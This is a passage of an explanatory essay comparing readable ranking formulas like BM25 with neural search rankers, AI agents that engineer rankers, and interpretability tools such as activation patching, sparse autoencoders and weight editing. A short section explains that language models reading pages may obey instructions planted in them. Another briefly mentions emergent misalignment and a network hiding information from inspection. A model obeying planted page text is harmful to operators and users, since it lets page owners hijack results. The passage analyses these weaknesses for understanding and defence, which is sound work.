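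Training a model on negation helps it handle negation but can worsen its results on other searches. Van den Elsen and colleagues raised one bi-encoder's negation score from 11% to 50%, but its score on ordinary web searches fell to 0.06, on a measure that gives 1 for putting a relevant result first and 0.5 for putting it second. The model had become worse at matching exact names and returned documents about other famous people. When the team stopped training at a point that balanced both tests, the model scored 49% on negation and 0.20 on ordinary searches.

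Most models also learned to handle only the kind of negation they were trained on. NevIR puts the negation in the documents, while the ExcluIR test puts it in the query, as in a request for Dutch flowers other than tulips. Only the cross-encoder improved on one test after training on the other. *E-SENS* (2026) describes a way to handle exclusions in queries without retraining. The method splits the query into parts and lowers the scores of documents that match what the person wants to exclude. An engineer can inspect this penalty even if a neural model supplies the scores.

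*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test that seems at first to favor BM25, the older formula. A language model edited documents to reverse one claim, for example changing a statement that a child's white blood cell count would return to normal into one that it often stayed high. When the edit changed less than 2% of the document, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. Two recent embedding models did so in 56% and 58%, close to chance.

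BM25 responds to the edit's wording rather than to the contradiction it creates. The edit may remove one of the query's words or make the document slightly longer, and either would lower its BM25 score. The embedding models gave the two versions almost the same score, which is a serious weakness if a person needs to know which claim is true. But that person couldn't use either kind of ranker's scores to identify which document denied the claim.

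### Text written to fool a neural ranker

BM25 caps the reward for repeating a word, but engineers can't read a similar limit from a neural network's weights. Abrishamchian and colleagues note that embedding models, neural re-rankers and language models that expand queries can all be brittle when someone subtly changes a text to mislead them.

Engineers can partly predict this from the geometry of embeddings. Bangachev and colleagues explain that a larger score gap between relevant and irrelevant documents makes retrieval more robust. If a relevant page scores 0.3 higher than an irrelevant one, the irrelevant page's embedding has to move by at least 0.3 to catch up. If the gap is 0.03, a tenth of that movement could be enough. Engineers can measure these gaps on past queries, but they find it much harder to predict how far a particular change in wording will move an embedding, so they still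 have to test the network with altered pages.

Engineers can also foresee a weakness in the design of language models that read pages directly. The model receives both the operator's instructions and the pages as text, so it may follow text that a page's owner has written to look like an instruction. BM25 doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't follow instructions. The limits in a mixed design can reduce the damage, but a manipulated page can still outrank others within those limits. Engineers can foresee the general weakness without knowing which wording will succeed.

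### The 2008 fear in hindsight

*Machines versus humans at Google* reported that the search team feared catastrophic errors from learned models, and that fear was well founded. A model can do well on BEIR and still miss most of the answers to "who likes apples?", and an engineer could not have predicted that failure from the model's design or its average score.

The fear is best supported for bi-encoders, which have to summarize a document before receiving the query. Cross-encoders were already more reliable than BM25 on most unfamiliar collections in 2021, and language models that process the documents and the query together did far better than bi-encoders on LIMIT and NevIR. But a large search engine may still depend on a weaker model to find the candidates that these stronger models rank.

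BEIR also reports averages, which could hide the kind of failure the team feared, such as a result as bad as Google's old one for "did the Holocaust occur". Researchers have good evidence about which kinds of text and query cause trouble, but much less about how often a live search engine returns a disastrous result.

The team's belief that a formula would be safer has less support. BM25 fails predictably on synonyms and negation, but that predictability helps searchers only if engineers act on it, for example by adding a neural model to find pages that use different words from the query. Google's more surprising failure came on ordinary queries, when content farms learned what its formula ranked highly.

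## How each design divides and scales engineering work

Google responded to the content farms by setting up a new team, which had to build signals for a ranker that many other people were changing at the same time. A large ranker needs this kind of work for as long as it is in use. Its engineers have to test thousands of ideas, launch the good ones without undoing each other's work, and leave a system that their successors can change.

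### Reusing human ratings

Google tests most ideas on searches whose results people have already graded. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that Google takes a sample of searches, 15,000 in his example, and asks raters to grade the results for all of them. It combines the grades into a score from 0 to 100, called information satisfaction or IS. To illustrate the scale, Nayak said that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point.

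An engineer tests an idea by changing the ranking code and running the same searches again. Most of the results already have grades, even if they now appear in a different order, so Google sends only the ungraded ones to raters. It then calculates the IS score of the changed version.

If each of the 15,000 searches shows ten results, the first round needs 150,000 ratings. A change that brings one new page into the results of 2% of the searches needs only 300 more, and a change that only reorders the results needs none. But a change that replaced half of all the results would need 75,000. The method therefore needs few new ratings only when changes are fairly narrow, and Nayak said most are.

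Engineers can run these tests on their own machines with little or no approval, but experiments on live users need more. Side-by-side tests, in which raters compare the old and new results, are slower because people have to judge every pair.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard that Google had run 616,386 of the cheap tests, probably in 2020. Neither Nayak nor the lawyer stated the year outright, but the lawyer had mentioned 2020 when introducing the chart, and the published counts for other years are different: 595,429 for 2018 (Search Engine Roundtable), 383,605 for 2019 (Google) and 894,660 for 2022 (RESONEO's *Google leak*). Google made about 4,500 changes to search in 2020, according to Search Engine Roundtable, so if the year is right, it ran about 137 of these tests for every change it launched.

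This method works for any kind of ranker, because raters can grade a page without knowing what software chose it. But a learned model takes longer to test because it has to finish training first, while engineers can test a change to a hand-set weight at once. Nayak gave training time as one reason not to use all the available data, since more data means a longer wait and fewer experiments. In 2017, Google cut the click history in Navboost from 18 months to 13 and found no meaningful change in quality. Retraining a network may also bring up more ungraded pages than adjusting one curve would, and raters have to grade each of them.

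### Working in parallel

Google's teams can improve separate signals at the same time. They can also work on "twiddlers" (the term used in notes from the U.S. Department of Justice), which re-rank results the system has already selected. For example, a team could use a twiddler to add variety to the results without changing any signals.

Search Engine Land's *Inside Google’s secret search systems* infers from a list of experiments that each product team also has its own space for testing, so that one team's tests don't disturb another's.

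But modules that work well separately can interfere with each other. Suppose two pages from one site score 10 and 9, and a page from another site scores 8. The page that scores 9 is new, so a freshness module adds 3 points to it. Another module halves the score of a site's lower-ranked page. If the freshness module runs first, the new page rises to 12 and ranks first, while the other page from its site drops to 5. If the freshness module runs second, the new page drops to 4.5, then rises to 7.5 and ranks last. Each team could test its module alone and find nothing wrong, but somebody still has to choose which runs first.

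A shared neural model can also support many teams. Nayak testified that Google used the language model MUM in about 90 launches in one year. Each project trained MUM for its own task, sometimes with very little data. The team behind the suicide help box, for instance, used a small set of searches by people in crisis. Google then uses MUM to train smaller, faster models that each do one job. A central group can improve the language model while other teams decide how to use it.

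Work on an end-to-end ranker is harder to divide. One group can prepare the data while another designs the network, but all their improvements go into the same set of weights. Because of this entanglement, two changes that each help alone may not help together. Bing's learned ranker is an intermediate case. Its engineers could develop features separately, but each retraining could change how much everyone else's features counted.

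### The delay that every team adds to

Even teams with separate code share a limit on how long a search can take. In June 2017, an internal Google email reported that Bing's results arrived 300 milliseconds sooner than Google's. Google's Folly program, short for "Friends of Low Latency", aimed to cut the average delay before results appear by the same amount.

Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the delay kept growing because teams that wanted to improve the results added images or more computation, and few of their members were experts on speed. A hundred launches that each added 3 milliseconds would account for the whole gap with Bing. Speed specialists did save time, but other teams' improvements used it up.

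At first, Google had a "latency tzar" who reviewed launches but couldn't really stop them. Later it gave each team a latency budget, which Nayak said seemed to work better. Readable code would not have kept total latency under control, because each team could understand how much it added while nobody was responsible for the total.

### Signals that outlive their authors

Complexity can build up in the same way, but it is harder to measure and budget for. Nikhil Dandekar, an engineer and manager at Bing from 2007 to 2013, described the pattern in an answer published by HuffPost. Engineers add rules that each improve the results a little, until the system becomes hard to work on. They then replace some rules with a learned model, or merge and remove old parts, and the complexity drops sharply. After that they start adding again, and complexity peaks slightly higher each time.

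Dandekar argued that machine learning often reduces complexity, because a well-designed learned system is simpler than a complicated set of rules. The graph was a guess about Google based on experience at Bing and other search engines, not a measurement.

The anonymous commenter who recalled Singhal's internal document blamed deep learning instead, and said faults in the newer systems often didn't show up in the metrics and got worse as teams built on top of them. If so, Google's tests would give little protection, because a change with a hidden fault could raise the IS score and launch. But the off-by-one error the commenter found was in an old formula.

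These are the opinions of two people, and both could be right. Rules and models can both pile up when teams keep adding them and rarely remove any. The tests that justify adding a signal also make it hard to argue for removing one. If a signal has become useless, deleting it doesn't change the IS score, so the engineer has no improvement to report. The signal may also handle a rare kind of search that isn't in the sample, and the person who knew about it may have left.

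### Daily retraining at Google's internal search

X gave no figures for its claim of simpler data pipelines. Saltonstall and Herrmann (2021), of Google, describe a similar change in more detail in *How to provide better search results with AI ranking*. Their example is Moma, the search site that Google employees use to find internal documents, which had over 130,000 users a week.

Moma's engineers used to adjust formulas with hundreds of weights by hand. They also kept separate lists of synonyms, so that searches for "Covid" and "Coronavirus" would find the same pages. Each change took so much work that pages on new topics were often slow to rise in the results.

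In 2018, the team began to use a learned model. It trains on the past four weeks of searches, with clicked results labeled 1 and the rest 0. Automatic checks and releases let the team put out a new model every day. Saltonstall and Herrmann say a relatively small team can now run the ranker without adjusting formulas or employing raters. When the pandemic began, the model could learn from employees' clicks which new pages they wanted.

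This is good evidence that learned weights can save a lot of routine work, though the article also promotes Google's machine-learning tools and gives no staff numbers from before and after. The team also had advantages that a public search engine lacks. Employees have little reason to spam their own company's search results, and a bad result is unlikely to make the news. Nayak's warning that people click on sensational headlines also matters less when employees are looking for a form or a manual.

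Much like Bing's, Moma's model combined signals such as a page's popularity, age and type, so it was not end-to-end either. The model took over setting the weights, which left the engineers more time for the work still done by hand. The team watched for sudden interest in a subject, such as equipment for working from home, and built special answers to put in the results.

### Search and design

The Moma team saved work because a computer can set weights automatically. In *Search versus design*, an essay about trust in AI systems, Alex Flint asks whether computers could also automate the engineering that produces readable systems.

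Flint distinguishes two ways of making things, search and design. In search, such as training a neural network, engineers define a measure of success and let a computer try many candidates until one scores well. In design, engineers alternate between building something that works and reorganizing it into parts that each have a simple, accurate description. A programmer can use a database without knowing how it stores each bit, because the description in terms of rows and tables is enough. Unlike search, design therefore produces an explanation of the thing along with the thing itself.

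Flint gives the example of a program that must sort lists of whole numbers without error. A network trained to do this might pass millions of tests, but there would always be longer lists and larger numbers that nobody had tried. To trust the network completely, Flint would want to work out what each part of it did. An engineer can follow the steps of a hand-written sorting program and see why they work for a list of any length.

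Flint argues that search does not favor readable parts because it selects programs only by their score. Most of the programs that could do a job are tangled, so a process that ignores readability will usually find a tangled one. Evolution is a partial counterexample, since it works by trial and error yet produced animals with separate organs whose functions people can understand. But biologists have needed centuries to work out those functions, so a system can have separate parts without coming with an explanation of what they do.

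Hand-built ranking mixes the two approaches. When Kevin Lacker took the square root of a signal because a curve of that shape might help, he was doing a small search by hand. Google's hundreds of thousands of tests are also partly a search, although an engineer wrote each candidate change and can usually describe it. Flint also warns that people produce tangled systems when they keep building without stopping to reorganize, which is what Dandekar described at the top of each sawtooth.

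Flint wrote that people had learned to automate search but not design, so computing power could improve only search. The essay proposes automating design enough to compete with search. Language models can now write and describe programs, which makes the proposal easier to test.

### Ranking formulas that a language model evolved

In *RankEvolve*, Nian, Park and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to try to improve BM25. They gave the model a working BM25 program and that program's results on 12 document collections. The model proposed edits, and the system tested each new version and kept the promising ones as starting points for further edits. After about 300 rounds, the researchers tested the best program on 16 other collections.

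They also limited how much the model could change. In one version, it could adjust only BM25's constants and choose between standard variants. In another, it could rewrite the separate parts of the formula but not how they fit together. In the third, it could rewrite almost everything. The score below is mostly the share of relevant documents that the program put in its top 100, with a smaller weight on nDCG.

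| What the model could change | Score on new collections | Milliseconds per query |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original BM25) | 49.8 | 57 |
| Constants and standard variants | 50.5 | 59 |
| Separate parts | 51.3 | 111 |
| Almost everything, after 177 rounds | 51.2 | 172 |
| Almost everything, after 293 rounds | 52.2 | 649 |

The gains carried over to new documents, so the model had not just fitted the 12 collections. The version that kept BM25's overall structure achieved almost two-thirds of the largest gain and took about a sixth of the time per query. The best program was better at finding relevant documents but not always at ordering them, and its nDCG@10 on the new BEIR collections fell from 48.2 to 47.9.

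Anyone can read the best program's formula. It compares the query and document using whole words, the first five letters of each word, pairs of words and three-letter fragments. Several of its terms have a plain purpose. For example, one gives a 25% boost to a document that matches every word in the query, and another reduces the influence of very common words. A word with a rarity value of 8 counts about 22 times as much as a word with a value of 1, instead of eight times.

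The evolved program would be much harder to debug than BM25. An engineer could still use subtraction to find which of its four comparisons put one document ahead of another, but each comparison is a product of six factors, some of which depend on the whole query. Nian and colleagues call the evolved programs "much more complex" than the originals and suggest finding a way to define and reward elegance. The programs also ran more slowly because the score ignored running time, although the model could see how long each program took.

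This is close to what Flint would predict. The researchers could explain the program's parts, but only after studying what the process had found. The language model helped keep the parts recognizable because it could add useful ideas that were missing. Several of its additions resemble methods that search researchers already knew.

### When a better score is only luck

Patel and Patel (2026), in *EvoRank*, used a similar method on Expedia hotel searches and found that it can appear to work when it doesn't. They let a language model rewrite the training goal of a decision-tree ranker. Scores rose steadily on the small set of searches that the system used to choose winners. But on about 60,000 new searches, the best new goal scored only 0.0002 nDCG points higher than the original, a difference that could easily be chance. Random changes did just as well, and ordinary tuning of the ranker's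 settings did better than both.

The small set of searches was too noisy. Chance alone could move a score by 0.007 or more, while most changes had real effects smaller than 0.005, so the system was mostly choosing versions that had scored well by luck. When Patel and Patel used almost four times as many searches for scoring, the gain on new searches tripled.

People run the same risk whenever they test many ideas on the same searches. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about one useless change in 40 will look like an improvement. An AI that proposes thousands of changes a day will therefore produce many false successes unless someone checks the changes on new data.

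Patel and Patel then let the model change the ranker's signals and the mix of models that combined them. Each of three runs took 50 rounds and cost about ten dollars, and all three beat a carefully tuned ranker on new searches. When they trained both rankers on the full data with comparable settings, the new one scored 0.462 on nDCG@10 and the tuned one 0.454. The new ranker would have finished 20th of 340 teams in a 2013 competition on the same data, ten places above the tuned one. The winners' hand-built systems still ranked higher, even though the model had received some of their published lessons.

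The selected signals are easy to understand. One compares a hotel's price with the prices of other hotels in the same search. But decision trees combine the signals, so the ranker as a whole is less readable than its code suggests.

Readable code helped in the first experiment. Patel and Patel removed the parts of the best training goal one at a time and found that one of them, a weight that changed from query to query, was harmful. Replacing it with a constant improved all three measures of quality, after only five tests. Neither they nor Nian and colleagues tested whether other engineers could maintain the evolved code, which a company would need to know before relying on it for years.

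### AI engineers for neural rankers

Companies also use language models to improve neural rankers, so easier programming doesn't necessarily give readable rankers an advantage. YouTube has used AI agents to propose and test changes to the neural network that ranks videos on its watch page. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) compares the agents' improvements with the launches that people made by the usual process in the previous six months. It reports that, on average, the agents' improvements did better than 64% of those launches when judged by their effect on YouTube as a whole, and better than 73% when judged by their effect on the watch page.

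*AutoRSE* (2026) tested agents on six recommendation tasks, giving them 12 hours and one high-end chip per task. The agents improved on strong existing systems in five of the six, by an average of 16.1%. They rarely changed the central algorithm and gained most from engineering refinements. Much of an engineer's work on a ranker consists of such refinements, so agents could save a great deal of labor without inventing new methods.

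For now, engineers still make some of the decisions. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents at Meta that write changes to large search rankers, train the new models and decide which changes to keep. Engineers set the goals and review the final model. In *AutoLR* (2026), agents do everything from research to preparing a finished candidate, but engineers decide whether to test it on users and whether to launch it.

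Meta has gone further with *CORAL* (2026), an agent that repeatedly adjusts the settings of a live recommender, using the measured effects of each change to choose the next. A separate program keeps every change within a fixed operating budget, much like the latency budgets Google gave its teams. The paper describes a path from human supervision toward letting the agent run by itself within limits.

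As AI agents write more of the changes, engineers spend a larger share of their time reviewing them. Engineers can often work out the effects of a change to a readable formula, but they have to rely mostly on tests for a change to a neural network. AI may therefore make readable rankers more attractive to companies that want people to check each change, but only if the agents keep the code simple enough for a person to follow.

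## Inspecting and editing trained neural rankers

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the numbers and connections inside a trained network that produce its outputs, and to describe them in terms a person can understand. If they succeed, engineers could read a neural ranker the way they read a formula, and would depend less on tests. A company could then keep the network's ranking quality and still trace a bad result to its cause and fix only that.

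Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2023 essay series *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* that people should judge interpretability tools by their practical use, as engineers judge other tools. For a ranker, the test is whether a tool has found an unknown fault, predicted a failure, or made a repair that simpler methods couldn't.

### Activation patching

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which move information between words. The numbers a head produces for an input are its activations. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two nearly identical inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see how much the output changes.

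Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, used this method on TAS-B, the bi-encoder that had favored very short documents in the BEIR tests. They wanted to know whether it keeps track of how often a query word occurs, as BM25 does. In their example, the query is "average snowfall nyc" and the passage mentions snowfall once. They made one version of the passage with an extra "snowfall" at the end, and another with the filler word "a" there, so that both had the same length. They then ran the network three times:

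1. They ran it on the filler version and recorded the score.
2. They ran it on the version with the extra word, and recorded the score and all the activations.
3. They ran it on the filler version again, but copied in one head's activations from the second run.

The effect of the head is

effect = (patched score − filler score) / (extra-word score − filler score)

Suppose the three scores are 70, 74 and 73. The effect is then 3/4, so copying that one head reproduces three-quarters of the score increase from the extra word.

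Four of TAS-B's 72 attention heads had a large effect, and patching in all four reproduced slightly more than the full benefit. Two of the four, in the first two layers, mostly attended to other occurrences of the same word, which a head would need to do to count words.

This explains only a small part of how TAS-B ranks documents. Chen and colleagues started with about 6,800 queries and kept the 100 for which the extra word changed the scores most. Even for those queries, the four heads mattered for documents near the top of the ranking but hardly at all for documents at the bottom.

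van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, repeated the experiment and found that the original code had put the filler word in the wrong place. When they corrected this, only three of the four heads still stood out. Chen and colleagues had also tried removing query words from documents and had found no important heads. The reproduction showed that only about 10% of those documents had contained the chosen word, so most pairs of documents were identical and there was nothing to measure.

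Van Marken and Petcu also kept adding copies of the same query word. All else equal, another copy can only raise a document's BM25 score. In TAS-B, the second added copy lowered the score in about 8% of cases, and the eleventh lowered it in 39%. Real pages rarely end with the same word eleven times, but engineers would still want to know that the ranker can behave this way.

The researchers learned this by comparing scores, which doesn't require looking inside the network. They then left these cases out of the patching analysis, so the heads they identified explain only the cases in which TAS-B behaved as expected. Chen and colleagues had also compared scores and found that, for some queries, TAS-B gave a word more weight at the beginning of a document than at the end. This may be because its training documents began with their titles.

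### A version of BM25 inside a cross-encoder

A cross-encoder reads the query and document together, so researchers can examine how it compares their words. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) studied a 12-layer cross-encoder using path patching, which copies one unit's output into a particular later unit while holding the rest of the network fixed. This shows which units pass information to which. Researchers call units that carry out a task together a circuit.

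Researchers found 13 attention heads in one neural ranker that match query words to document words. These heads attend strongly to the same word and weakly to related ones, so a passage about Quebec can score slightly higher for a query that mentions Toronto. For most of the heads, each repetition of a word in the document adds less than the one before. The network's table of word embeddings contains a value for each word that closely tracks its rarity, which BM25 calls IDF. Four heads in the second-to-last layer appear to combine the matches with the rarity values.

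To check this account, Lu and colleagues wrote it as a formula:

score ≈ sum over query words of (a × rarity + b × match + c × rarity × match)

They fitted the constants to the cross-encoder's scores and tested the result on documents from 12 collections.

| Ranker | Correlation with the cross-encoder's scores (median) | nDCG@10 (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | | 0.510 |
| Fitted formula | 0.84 | 0.451 |
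| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.527 |
| Formula with random inputs | 0.00 | 0.350 |

A correlation of 0.84 means the formula accounts for about 71% (0.84²) of the variation in the cross-encoder's scores, compared with 21% for BM25. This is a good result for such a short formula.

Lu and colleagues also report that the formula achieved 88.4% of the cross-encoder's nDCG@10, but this figure overstates how complete the account is. All the rankers reordered only BM25's top ten documents, so even random inputs achieved 69%. The formula covers about 63% of the gap between random inputs and the cross-encoder. BM25 also scored slightly higher than the cross-encoder on these documents, so the test shows little about what makes a cross-encoder better than BM25 on other searches.

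A search company may most need to understand the part of the score that the formula misses. The formula adds up matches for separate words, so it doesn't capture how the words relate to each other, and the pharmacy query depended on that relationship. Engineers also couldn't replace the network with the formula, because they have to run the network to get the match values.

Researchers usually check a circuit by replacing the signals outside it and seeing whether it still behaves like the whole network. This check also has a problem, because the replacement changes the signals the circuit receives. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size in language models and found that the check can favor the circuit that reproduces the model's behavior less well. Lu and colleagues' formula is safer in this respect, because they compared it with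 the network's ordinary scores.

### Sparse autoencoders

To use activation patching, researchers need to know what they are looking for, such as word counts. A sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody has thought of. It is a small extra network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. The longer list is useful because a network often represents more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, so each number plays a part in many concepts.

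Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, give the standard form. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes the features h and then uses them to rebuild x:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = W′h + b′

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and W′ and the constants b and b′ to minimize

loss = Σ (x − x̂)² + λ × Σ |h|

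The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes the total size of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose x is (3, 4), and each feature stands for a direction of length 1. Two features that point along the axes would need values of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A single feature that points toward (3, 4) would need a value of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favors features that match directions the network uses often, and researchers hope these correspond to concepts.

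A larger λ leaves fewer active features to read but loses more information. Klenitskiy and colleagues measured this in a film recommender by replacing one layer's activations with those rebuilt by an autoencoder with 2,048 features.

| λ | Average number of active features | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 102 | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.041 |

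The recommender had learned only from which films people chose, without titles or genres, but the researchers still found features for Star Wars films, Japanese animation and films from the 1980s. Reliability varied by genre, with a correlation between the genre and its best feature of 0.71 for horror and 0.29 for crime. The average was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best single unit of the original network.

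Features from text can be hard to interpret. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about Marx's theory of profit that a bi-encoder matched to a passage on surplus value. An ordinary sparse autoencoder found several features in both texts, but one was labelled "Detailed explanations of concepts", which wouldn't help an engineer. Cai and colleagues trained small networks to estimate the embedding a document would have if it were rewritten as a summary, a statement of purpose, or questions and answers. With these extra embeddings, the shared features included "Surplus value and capitalist profit".

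Removing the shared features from documents' embeddings lowered their similarity to the query on all seven data sets, so the features do affect the score. The average drop was larger than with the ordinary autoencoder. Adding the three extra embeddings to the scoring also raised one retriever's average nDCG@10 from 61.5 to 64.2. Work on interpretability can therefore lead to a better ranker, though this gain didn't require readable features.

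*Latent Terms* uses the features themselves to rank documents. It represents each word or word fragment by 16 active features out of 32,768, sums each feature's values over the document, and gives BM25 these totals in place of word counts. One feature responds to "buy", "bought" and "purchase", so a query with one of these words can match a page with another. The table gives the average nDCG@10 on 15 BEIR collections, where BM25 on ordinary words scored 41.9.

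| Neural retriever | Its own scoring | BM25 on its features |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever (bi-encoder) | 41.5 | 47.4 |
| Nomic (bi-encoder) | 52.1 | 52.6 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one embedding per word) | 54.7 | 50.0 |

This is a big improvement on the earlier *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025), where ranking with such features lost a lot of quality. An engineer can now find by subtraction which features put one page above another. But more than half of the features stand for broad topics such as software development, and knowing that two texts share such a topic often won't explain a bad result.

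The method also fixes much of Contriever's failure on LIMIT, the test with queries such as "who likes apples?" Contriever's own scoring put 5% of the correct answers in its top 100, and BM25 on Contriever's features put 73% there, without retraining Contriever. But BM25 on ordinary words reached 96%, so by Casper's standard this result isn't yet a reason to use the tool. The researchers also say their method doesn't fully match a system that combines embeddings with ordinary word matching.

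### Steering

Once people have labeled a feature, they can change its value while the network is running, and the later layers then use the new value. Researchers call this steering. When Klenitskiy and colleagues raised the science-fiction feature to 2 for a person whose recommendations were mostly action films and thrillers, some science fiction appeared in the list. At 5, every film in the list was science fiction, but many were also action films or thrillers, so the person's tastes still affected the recommendations.

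Steering a feature for one genre also changes how often other genres appear. Raising the feature for children's films reduced the share of dramas, thrillers and crime films, and raising the one for fantasy also brought in more adventure films. Steering values between −2 and 2 usually lowered nDCG by less than 10%, but values beyond 5 in either direction could lower it much further. A hand-written rule that added points to every science-fiction film would also push other films down, but engineers could calculate which ones.

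Klenitskiy and colleagues compared their autoencoder with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples which direction in the activations corresponds to a genre. Steering with the probe worked about as well as steering with the autoencoder for science fiction, action and fantasy, better for children's films, and worse for westerns. A company that already has genre labels therefore gains little by using the autoencoder to steer by genre.

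Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, used tags that people had added to films to label features as "knobs" for users and editors. They describe a person by the active features and mix in one knob:

new profile = (1 − α) × old profile + α × knob

For a fan of classic Hollywood films, setting α to 0.15 on the "David Lynch" knob added *Mulholland Drive* to the list. With no knobs adjusted, describing each person by only 32 active features kept 94% of the recommender's nDCG, or 97% with a different training loss. This drop of 3% to 6% is similar to that of a readable ranker on Web30K.

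The result depended on the recommender's design. In a second recommender, many tags shared the same most representative feature, and steering with those features failed completely. An engineer would therefore have to retest the steering after replacing the underlying model.

Steering can also fail when an engineer chooses the wrong feature. Researchers often use a score to pick features that seem to control a behavior. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tested such scores in four language models. Depending on the model, one score was typically about 130 to 400 times as large as the actual effect of steering, and it had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases. In a ranker, a wrong sign could mean demoting the pages an engineer wanted to promote.

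Cai and colleagues tested steering in text search more carefully, using 30% of the queries to choose useful features and the rest to test them. Suppressing these features generally lowered ranking quality, and strengthening them maintained or improved it, except on a collection of tweets about many subjects. They measured these changes against embeddings rebuilt by the autoencoder, so the gains don't show that steering would improve the original ranker.

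Researchers disagree about whether sparse autoencoders are the best tool for steering. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues find that methods trained on labeled examples are often better than sparse autoencoders at detecting and steering known concepts, and that writing instructions for a language model often works better still. They still prefer sparse autoencoders for exploration, when nobody knows which concepts to label. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

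OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the internal feature behind emergent misalignment. They would have had trouble guessing that feature, but they didn't need the autoencoder to notice the misbehavior or to remove almost all of it.

### Editing weights

Steering has to happen every time the network runs. An engineer who wants a permanent repair can change the weights. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced a method called ROME for changing a single fact in a language model, such as the city where a landmark stands. They used a form of activation patching to find the layers that recall the fact, then made a small change to one layer's table of weights, W:

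new W = W + u vᵀ

For an input x, the edit adds u × (v · x) to the layer's output. The number v · x measures how strongly the input triggers the edit. The method sets u and v so that v · x is 1 for the subject of the fact and close to 0 for everything else.

Such an edit also affects other inputs for which v · x isn't 0. Suppose an engineer uses one to change how a ranker treats "used cars". If v · x is 0.9 for "second-hand cars", that query gets 90% of the change, which is probably welcome. If v · x is 0.3 for "used car parts", that query gets 30%, which may not be. The engineer can calculate v · x for any query before making the edit, so the change is easier to examine than a full retraining. But later layers transform the result, so v · x alone isn't enough to predict how far a page will move.

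A later method from the same group, MEMIT, makes thousands of edits at once and spreads them over several layers. Small side effects can then add up. Suppose 1,000 edits each disturb an unrelated query by 1% of a full edit. The total disturbance is about 32% of one edit (√1000 × 0.01) if the individual disturbances point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, but ten full edits if they all point the same way. A search company that repaired thousands of bad results this way would need to keep checking the results it hadn't meant to change.

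Lu and colleagues tried a simpler edit on their cross-encoder. They had found the number that tracks each word's rarity, so they changed it for one word in a query, such as "computer" in "computer science department number". They scored two artificial documents, "computer computer computer" and "science science science". Making "computer" count as rarer generally raised the first document's score, and making it count as more common lowered the score, but the trend reversed in parts of the range.

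In BM25, raising a word's weight always raises the score of a document that contains it, but this isn't guaranteed in the edited cross-encoder. In both systems, the edit affects every query that contains the word. In the cross-encoder, the rest of the network also uses the same embedding, so the edit might change how the model processes "computer" in ordinary text, and a test on two artificial documents can't show whether it does.

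### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train the network so that people can read it. Additive rankers and SPLADE do this by restricting how the final score is added up. OpenAI's researchers instead restricted the connections inside a transformer. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, in some cases to less than 1%. Each unit then receives information from far fewer others, so there are fewer connections to trace.

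*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that weight-sparse transformers had circuits about 16 times smaller for a set of simple tasks than ordinary transformers that predicted text about as well. Removing only a task's circuit sharply reduced performance on that task, which shows that the network relied on it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of these networks' nonzero weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary networks.

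Barez and colleagues report that training a network to be readable in this way takes much more computation than usual, and that removing more weights from a network of a given size makes it less capable. A larger network can make up for some of this loss, but researchers have struggled to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. If only 1% of the weights are nonzero, a network with 50 million nonzero weights needs tables with room for 5 billion.

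Those limits rule out today's leading language models, but many rankers are much smaller, so a weight-sparse ranker might be practical before a weight-sparse chatbot. The published experiments, however, used text prediction and simple tasks rather than search. OpenAI's researchers also trained "bridges", which convert activations between an existing network and a sparse one. If bridges worked well for rankers, a company could keep serving users with its ordinary network and study a sparse copy.

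Barez and colleagues describe two approaches that restrict other parts of a network. One fine-tunes an existing language model until each attention head attends to only a few words, and the model performs almost as well as before. This could suit rankers, because Lu and colleagues had to work out much of their circuit from attention patterns. The other, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, passes the value on each connection through a curve and adds up the results, like a Google additive ranker with many layers. People can plot each curve, but these networks take more computation to train and haven't worked convincingly at the size of a large language model.

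Training for readability can also push information into places where people don't look. Barez and colleagues describe an early method that made the most active units in each layer easier to interpret. The network kept other information in units with very small activations, which a later step amplified again. An engineer who read only the most active units would have missed some of the information the network was using.

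### The 2027 goal

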